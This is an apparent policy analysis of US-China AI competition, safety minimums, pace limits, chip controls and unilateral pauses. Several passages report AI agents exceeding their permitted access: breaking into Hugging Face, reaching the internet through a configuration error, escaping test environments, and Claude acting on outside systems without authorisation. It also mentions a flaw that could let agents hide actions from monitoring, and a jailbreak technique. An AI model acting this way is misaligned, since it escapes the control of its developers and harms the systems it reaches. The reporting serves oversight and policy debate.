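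The simulation's ceiling is cruder than the project's proposed regime. Simulated developers can only slow down and move compute into safety research, but real developers could change the kind of AI they build. The proposed regime would also relax the limit if China sped up. I therefore treat the 97% as a warning about a fixed ceiling that developers ignore until they reach it, not as a forecast for every safety-case regime.

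A developer can do better by preparing early. In one of the companion paper's simulations, it spends the first year entirely on safety research and then puts all its spare compute into safety as development proceeds. It stays under the ceiling, with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and uses the same 12 months of delay as the developer that waits for the ceiling to slow it down. However, its customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive, and the simulation includes no rival.

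### Whether a cheap floor buys much safety

Critics can object that the least demanding floors are easy to adopt only because they require so little. A company can meet them with a weak safety plan, and they don't cover many foreign models. Amodei, whose company supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, writes that transparency is no longer enough.

American businesses already use foreign models heavily. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the analyst Paul Kedrosky that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models. A law that made only American models safer would not affect that use.

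But much of the danger from AI may come from the leading country's own labs. In Gan's simulation of an unrestrained race, the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk, so a rule that improves the leader's safety can help a lot even if the follower ignores it. That figure assumes the leader finishes first and ends the danger. The recent Hugging Face break-in is a real example of this danger, since it began in an American company's own tests. A disclosure law probably wouldn't have prevented it, but prompt incident reports can help other labs avoid the same mistake.

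Better protection against theft would help the leading country even if no rival adopted the rule. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer for safety work, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Stronger security would achieve only part of this, because followers also learn from published research and from the outputs of models on sale. Unlike SB 53, Amodei's proposal would set security standards and require companies to test their security with simulated break-ins.

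The benefit is shortest-lived for misuse. A criminal who can't get help from an American model can turn to an open model with fewer safeguards once one is capable enough. For cyberattacks, that takes only about four to seven months. The delay can still help, because companies can use the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have a comparable one.

MacCarthy would extend the floor to foreign open models by requiring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host only those that had passed American safety tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, areas in which the Institute for Security and Technology finds no agreed testing methods. If the requirement took effect before those methods existed, websites might have to take down models that thousands of American companies use because nobody could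 certify them.

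## What the contest between the United States and China adds

In an interview broadcast on November 8, 2026, President Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he doesn't "mind guardrails" on AI. But he didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Some people who want stricter AI rules also fear that the United States could fall behind. That fear is a better reason to reject a two-year pause than a safety minimum that delays developers by a few days, because the pause would put the American lead at much more risk.

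### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case in detail. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to enforce their rule, and AI could do much of that work. An army could start using a new skill, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks of a model acquiring it. AI would also speed up research on chips and biotechnology, so a lead in AI could become a lead in other security technologies. Anthropic gives the example of its model Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

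On this view, losing first place is a danger to weigh against the dangers of AI itself. Suppose that a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by r and raises the chance that China takes the lead by q. If a catastrophe would do damage D and a Chinese lead would do damage L, the rule is worth adopting alone when

r · D > q · L

A rule might lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but raise the chance of a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks the two outcomes would be equally bad should accept the rule only if it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than one point. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe should accept an increase of up to 10 points.

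The argument is strong against a long one-sided pause, because q rises steeply once the pause outlasts the lead, but it is much weaker against a floor. If compute grows fivefold a year, as assumed earlier, a floor would use up a seven-month lead only if it added more than 150% to the cost of every American training run, even if Chinese developers had no extra costs. A floor that slowed all American research by 10% would take almost six years to use up that lead, unless China sped up in the meantime.

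Anthropic doesn't use competition with China as an argument against safety minimums. It warns that if Chinese labs catch up, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments will hesitate to make rules. It wants the United States to extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by restricting China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models. With a lead that long, the country could slow down for a year or more and still be ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, Amodei has since written that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to pace AI development, because regulation also covers the unwilling ones.

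Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips and couldn't copy its models, so it has a financial interest in its view of the danger. A longer lead would let a government slow down without falling behind, but wouldn't make it likely to do so. A government that was 18 months ahead might instead decide that racing was working and continue.

### The Trump administration's position

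Trump has gone back and forth on AI controls. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said his administration was considering controls but had to keep the country ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). By mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres served Chinese interests. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who wanted to "regulate smartly" but thought AI companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

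The November interview was therefore a change in Trump's position, from opposing new rules in general to opposing rules that would lose the United States its lead. He didn't say which safeguards he would accept. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, took a similar position. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

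Opponents of state AI laws have used the same argument against safety minimums. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The ban, which never became law, would have blocked state disclosure rules as well as stricter ones.

| Speaker | Safety floors | Pace limits |
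|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | Against new ones | Against |
| Trump, November 2026 | Open to some | Against any that would put the country behind China |
| Vance, September 2026 | For "smart" rules, but suspicious of those that companies request | Not mentioned |
| Bessent, November 2026 | For exchanging testing methods with China | Wants American labs to stay ahead |
| Supporters of the 2025 ban | Against state ones | Against state ones |
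| Anthropic | For | For, as long as China doesn't overtake |

The administration has also been willing to hold up an American product. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos as the first use of American export controls on a model rather than chips. The Commerce Department cited a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Officials must therefore have considered some delay to an American lab tolerable.

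### Three promises that Abiri rejects

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who teaches at Peking University, attacks the use of this argument against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. On that view, q · L in the comparison above is always larger, however little a rule slows anyone. Trump's November remarks don't go that far, but the 2025 ban came close.

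Abiri identifies three promises behind this view and rejects them all. One is that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But the American lead, measured in months on Epoch's index, has lasted since 2023. Rivals match each American advance within months, but American companies have stayed ahead by making further advances.

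This supports Abiri's case against dropping a safety minimum that causes only a few days' delay, because the time gained would soon matter little. It gives less support to limits on pace. If a country stays ahead only by continuing to advance, a rule that stops it from advancing will eventually make it lose the lead.

Abiri disputes another promise, that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research Abiri cites concerns the environment. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

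The finding of small effects is enough to defend a cheap safety minimum, and it fits the cost estimates for SB 53. The claim that rules make an industry faster needs more support. Emission standards created demand for a new kind of car, but requiring developers to publish a safety plan creates no new market for AI models. Research on rules that happened to cost industry little also can't be evidence about a compute cap, which is meant to slow the industry down.

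The last promise is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri considers three periods, a division borrowed from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, the dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. After that, AI could help small groups build biological weapons, and later developers could lose control of very capable systems. If every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them face these dangers, which is why Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation.

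Abiri is in effect denying that safety rules put countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether that is right depends on how much of the danger comes from a country's own developers. American tests would do little against a biological weapon designed with a Chinese open model, so American rules alone can't provide all the safety that Abiri attributes to regulation.

### What China requires of its developers

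Trump's fear of falling behind depends partly on his claim that "China has no guardrails", which he made in the *60 Minutes* interview, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He had put it differently in September, when he told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports.

China has regulated AI for years. Graylin and Rosenwasser list rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, it must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies must display the registration numbers in their products, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. They are responsible for their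 services' outputs and training data. The regulator can fine or blacklist a company, or suspend its service.

China's approach has also expanded beyond general chatbots. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Sheehan calls the Chinese regulations the world's most extensive and detailed.

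Most of these are safety minimums in legal form, since they don't cap compute or capability. Requiring approval before launch is stricter than anything in SB 53.

The content of China's rules is a poorer match for the safety minimums. According to Sheehan, the early rules were meant to keep AI from disrupting the government's control of information. Testing whether a chatbot repeats banned political claims doesn't address the risk of biological weapons or loss of control. The registration duty covers services offered to the public, so it wouldn't apply to a model that a lab used only for its own research.

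The published record of Chinese labs suggests that the rules haven't made them test for the worst dangers. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests models, used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Labs can test without publishing the results, but if the Chinese assessment checked seriously for this kind of misuse, DeepSeek would probably have had to fix the problem.

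Trump is therefore wrong that China has no guardrails, although it seems to have few against the dangers that frontier safety laws are meant to address. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate China's restraint when they write that if American caution was waiting for China to reciprocate, "the reciprocity had already been there". Their comparison of the United States, the EU and China shows that Beijing regulates its companies heavily, but not that it matches American restraint on frontier AI. It marks China as enforcing rules in all seven areas it covers, including social welfare, where China's entry is its "common prosperity" agenda.

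Their more modest point, that regulating at home need not amount to unilateral disarmament, holds up better. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models, or about 25 a month since the 2023 rules took effect, and Chinese labs stayed within months of the American frontier throughout that period. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the rules, and the authors concede that heavy regulation probably contributed to Europe's shortage of frontier companies. But the Chinese experience makes it hard to believe that any review before release would cripple an industry.

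Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that Beijing isn't sprinting towards very capable AI. Their evidence is that it discouraged Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips when the United States allowed some exports. The H200 is better than the Chinese chips available to those labs, but Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. The example therefore shows that Beijing will accept weaker models today for independence later, but not that it would accept them for safety.

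Graylin and Rosenwasser, like Anthropic, reject the idea of a race with a finish line. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which the quality of the best models matters most, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think the winner will be the country that spreads AI through its industries most widely and safely. If they are right, delaying the best models by a few weeks hardly matters to the contest, and Alexander has good reason to worry more about rules for the businesses that use AI.

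### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that each country improve its own safety rules without waiting for the other. Under this approach, called "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would both continue to advance the technology. Each would reduce the risks because its national security requires it, and the most important decisions would be made inside the two countries instead of between them.

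Sheehan still wants the two countries to talk, because they could learn from each other how to detect dangerous abilities in AI models, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety, while Chinese officials have more experience with registering and testing models at scale. The talks would also show each government how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan expects that if neither government has any information, both will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win.

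Sharing safety techniques could help a rival build more capable models as well as safer ones. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable should probably be shared even with adversaries. If China's programme had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would also harm Americans, making it 25% safer would cut that chance to 7.5%. If the gain in capability made Chinese research 2% faster, China would gain about a week a year. Most people would accept that exchange, but sharing a method for testing whether AI can design a pathogen might help a rival much more.

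The proposal doesn't require trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American officials can ask detailed questions, and the answers will usually show whether they have thought about the problem. Sheehan would also keep chip controls out of the talks, because a government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly.

This supports the view that a country can adopt safety minimums alone. A country has a reason to adopt rules that protect it from its own developers' mistakes, whether or not its rival does the same. China, for example, wrote its rules for its own purposes and asked for nothing in return.

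This support is limited, however, because a government that assumes the worst about its rival may weaken its own safety minimums, even if they impose little burden. Sheehan wants a dialogue partly to prevent this. A country can adopt minimums alone, but it may find them easier to keep if it knows that its rival has them too.

Sheehan's approach offers little to supporters of pace limits. He thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus. He also accepts that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

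### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing have begun to do some of what Sheehan suggests. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held the first round in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

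Trump said before his September summit with Xi in Washington that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House then announced that the two governments would discuss risks and benefits in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and would open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to disclose.

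In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchanges he described would not slow AI development in either country.

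The United States and China can use an incident channel to warn each other only about accidents their governments know of. The United States has no federal law that makes frontier developers report safety incidents, and the state laws send reports to state officials. A national safety minimum that required prompt reporting would therefore make the channel more useful.

Beijing hasn't offered to slow down either. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition" and called for open development that benefits everyone. He was mainly answering Trump's talk of a contest, not formally replying to Amodei, but he gave no sign that China wanted to discuss speed. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that competition over AI isn't zero-sum and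 could be healthy. In the newspaper's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), she contrasted China's "relatively complete" regulation with American companies' belief that the winner takes everything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their clearest result on AI was an agreement, according to Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This restricts how armies use AI but not what developers build, so it is neither a safety minimum nor a limit on pace. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

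Trump and Xi gave different messages on civilian AI. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. But Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Back in Washington on November 20, he announced that they would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not describe their content or give a date.

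The phrase could cover anything from shared testing methods to a common limit. Testing seems much more likely, given what Bessent had described ten days earlier. Shan Guo, an analyst at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely because a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had left Beijing unsure whom in Washington to talk to. The United States also tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

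The record so far consists of talks about testing, a promised warning system and one principle for military use. Both governments are willing to discuss safety measures that each could apply at home, but neither has offered to limit the pace of AI development. This is consistent with the common view that a country can adopt safety minimums alone while limits on pace depend on its rivals, though diplomats tend to start with easy subjects however hard the rest are.

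### What the new Congress might do

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 and take control in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Politicians who argue that the United States cannot adopt safety rules while it competes with China may now lose votes for it.

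Most of the proposals set minimum standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is expected to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, so a federal law probably wouldn't replace stricter state laws.

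Some Republicans also support safety minimums. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a frontier safety bill in June, and members of both parties want developers to manage risk under a mandatory framework. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's outgoing chairman, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports.

Pace limits have some supporters too. Crowell & Moring mentions bipartisan interest in a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development. Neither idea appears in Cantwell's framework.

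Any bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The National Law Review expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 election. Trump's stated condition is that a law not leave the country far behind China, and most of the proposed minimums should meet it. Cantwell's audits are harder to judge. A 30-day audit before each release would fit within the current American lead, but an audit that a company can't pass until it proves its model safe might not. Her framework leaves the standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, so Congress could vote for the audits before anyone knows how long they will take.

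## Slowing down without a prior promise from the rival

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit the pace of AI development, so a country that wanted to slow down soon would have to begin without a promise from its rival. The United States could use up part of its lead, lengthen the lead first, put pressure on rival programmes, or stop briefly and invite China to do the same. Only the last option depends on China's goodwill, but China's reaction could make any of the four fail.

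### Spending part of the lead

A country that is ahead can pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right.

A short pause may set the leader back less than it seems, because the leader can regain some of the lost ground. In the earlier example, the United States is six months ahead and China gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. A two-month American halt would shrink the lead to the equivalent of about 4.2 months. When American labs restarted at full speed, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would move more slowly than before. Under Gan's simplified equations, the United States would regain half of the lost ground in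 about five months, or in about eight months if diffusion supplied half of China's progress. If Chinese labs copied nothing, the United States would never regain the two months.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would use its lead to slow down. They write that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but shown little concern for whether very capable AI would be properly aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes too easily that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. These are strong objections to racing now and slowing down near the end, but they matter less for a pause of a few weeks today, which requires neither a monopoly nor a large lead.

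### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

No country has tried even a short pause, but two American companies have. OpenAI's first pause, in the summer of 2026, included the two-week halt to reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

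Even so, OpenAI continued much of its work. It carried on with smaller training runs under stricter controls, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days after restarting its large run, it said it would release Astra soon.

The second pause lasted 11 days. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models until October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training.

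An 11-day pause can therefore be useful when the problem is a security hole, though the company may not find every hole. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found other flaws in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

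Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused some work after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists the paused work as outside cyber tests of unreleased models and several weeks of reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments.

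Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before resuming its usual work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company used the time to build a monitor that ends a task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some high-risk environments were still on hold.

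Anthropic paused in response to its own incidents, not to match OpenAI, so this was not reciprocity. There is also no good evidence that a competitor gained from either company's restraint. Models that rivals released in those weeks would have been in development long before, so their launch dates can't show whether the restraint helped them.

Anthropic's pause is more surprising because the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. When its own systems failed a few months later, it stopped part of its training without waiting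 for anyone else. Anthropic still says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing.

These cases are weaker evidence about a national pause than they seem. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they set the company back by at most about 12% of a seven-month lead. But the American lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, and other American companies kept working, so OpenAI risked its own position more than the country's. A law that stopped all American AI companies for 25 days would be a better test.

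A pause can also help a company compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

The safeguards that OpenAI added may slow it more than the pauses did. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If all of its research needed that much extra compute, it would be about 9% slower under Gan's square-root rule, a loss of roughly a month every year. The true loss is probably smaller, since OpenAI monitors only part of its work this way. But a country that made such monitoring a compulsory safety minimum could lose more time to it than to an occasional short pause.

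### Lengthening the lead with chips and secrecy

Export controls on chips slow a rival's own research, while better security slows diffusion. Neither needs the rival's agreement. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 10 to 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on smuggling, but only about twice as much if it allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China directly.

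The table uses those ratios to estimate how long China would take to catch up after an American halt. The estimates are based on a six-month American lead and Gan's square-root rule for China's own research. They also assume that both countries use chips equally well, that the ratio between their total computing power is the same as the ratio between the computing power they add, and that diffusion supplies the rest of China's progress.

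| China's access to American chips | American compute as a multiple of China's | China's own research speed, compared with America's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | 18% | 12.5 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 32% | 10 months |
| Direct sales allowed | 2 | 71% | 7 months |

On these rough figures, allowing the sales would take about three months off the time the United States could stop. The real loss would probably be larger, because Chinese labs with that many chips would also narrow the six-month lead. The 2% that Alexander allows for safety rules would amount to four or five days. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* therefore calls some opponents of safety rules inconsistent, since they warn about losing to China but support selling it chips.

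The projection dates from 2025, and American policy has since moved in both directions. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has loosened its controls repeatedly, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them, so part of the American advantage now depends on a decision that Beijing could reverse. The United States has also tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere in Asia. Epoch AI's estimates imply a roughly sevenfold ratio, which covers 2022 to June 2026 rather than 2026 alone, but it suggests that the actual advantage is closer to the tenfold case than the twofold one.

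Gan compares security and chip controls in simulations that start from a 12-month catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. This seems to favour security, but the simulations leave out how hard or expensive each change would be, and halving diffusion might be much harder than cutting research speed by a quarter.

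The comparison also depends on how much the rival copies. For small changes, Gan shows that

months gained from cutting the rival's own research ≈ proportion cut × lead

months gained from cutting diffusion ≈ proportion cut × (catch-up time − lead)

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the rival's own research adds about 0.6 months. In the table's tenfold case, the catch-up time is only 10 months, and a 10% cut in diffusion would add about 0.4 months, while the same cut in the rival's own research would still add 0.6. Chip controls therefore matter more, compared with secrecy, when China relies less on American models.

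Controls on new chips also take time to work, because the rival keeps the chips it already has, so a country that wants to pause in two years should tighten the controls now. Enforcement looks cheap compared with the sums at stake. Alexander wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling, had about $50 million a year for its work on chips. He also favours tags that let governments track where chips are, which would make smuggling harder now and could help inspectors monitor an agreement later.

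American labs could also withhold their best models. *America First* suggests that labs could release models more slowly without slowing their internal progress much, so the United States could give Chinese developers less to copy and still keep its lead. Withholding models would also limit misuse. However, it would not slow the development that many supporters of a pause fear most, and the public would know less about the most capable models.

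### Threats and chip coalitions

A country might instead try to make its rival slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage the attempt. If every government knows this, each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

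A government would first spy to find out what its rival was building. It could then use insiders or cyberattacks to spoil training runs and, as a last resort, attack data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that a limited attack doesn't start a war by mistake, and to build data centres far from cities. A country that relied on this threat could slow its own labs without a promise from China, as long as it could see a Chinese breakout coming and stop it.

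Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that this would work. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so the two governments could disagree about who was ahead or whether anyone had crossed a line. But if one of them saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly, it might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

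The threat is therefore least believable early on, when a government could use it to prevent a race, and most dangerous near the end of one. It also applies to the leader first. American companies are closest to any line the two governments might draw, so China would probably have reason to threaten American data centres before the United States had reason to threaten Chinese ones.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the institute that wants a worldwide halt, relies more on controlling the chip supply. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. If the countries that control these steps agreed to stop, they could deny chips and chipmaking equipment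 to everyone else, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could also ban AI services from outside the group. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would progress from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware.

This is a good answer to the objection that a pause must include every country, but it doesn't solve the problem of China, because the MIRI team expects both the United States and China to be members. A coalition without China could only do more of what export controls already do, and China has many chips and an industry working on each step of the supply chain. The team thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, since the second country would catch up and then continue.

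Pressure on the chip supply could also make a rival build its own chips faster. Alexander doesn't believe that a large American lead would raise chip independence from about fifth to first among the Chinese government's priorities, because he thinks China wants independence whatever the United States sells. Beijing's lukewarm response to the H200 supports his view. But export controls help Beijing create demand for Chinese chips. They probably slow China for several years and may strengthen its chip industry after that. Alexander reports that Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, so that later benefit to its industry matters less for a pause in the next few years than for one in the late 2030s.

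The more serious danger is conflict. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could help turn a crisis over the island into a war. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, open threats and a tighter blockade on chips could persuade Beijing to start racing.

### Osgood's alternative to threats

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile countries to start cooperating before they trust each other. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

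One country announces a conciliatory step in advance, explains that it is part of a policy to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond in whatever form the rival chooses. It takes the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The step must be easy to verify and small enough that the country could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. The country keeps taking small steps for a while, because the rival may suspect a trick at first. If the rival responds, the next steps can be larger. If the rival exploits one of them, the country answers firmly but only enough to restore the balance.

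The United States could apply this to AI by announcing that no American company would begin a training run above a certain size for 60 days. It would need a law or the companies' consent. It could let foreign experts inspect the largest data centres during that time, and name Chinese measures that would persuade it to extend the halt.

In the earlier example, a six-month lead would shrink by only about 1.8 months' worth of progress even if the halt stopped all American progress, and the United States would regain part of that. The loss seems small enough to meet Osgood's condition. A one-year halt would not meet it, because it could use up the whole lead before the United States knew whether China would respond.

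For example, China could respond by requiring its labs to test open models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them, instead of adopting a freeze that would keep it in second place.

### Five first moves with weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union made several moves of this kind with nuclear and biological weapons. The results varied a great deal.

| First move | What the first mover gave up | Did the rival match it? | How long it held |
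|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test halts, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Yes, after an earlier Soviet halt had failed | 34 months |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Yes, with a treaty eight weeks later | Decades |
| Nixon, 1969 | Biological weapons | On paper, but the Soviet Union cheated | The American renunciation lasted |
| Gorbachev, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | No | Almost 19 months |
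| Bush, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Yes, eight days later | Largely held, with disputes over Russia's part |

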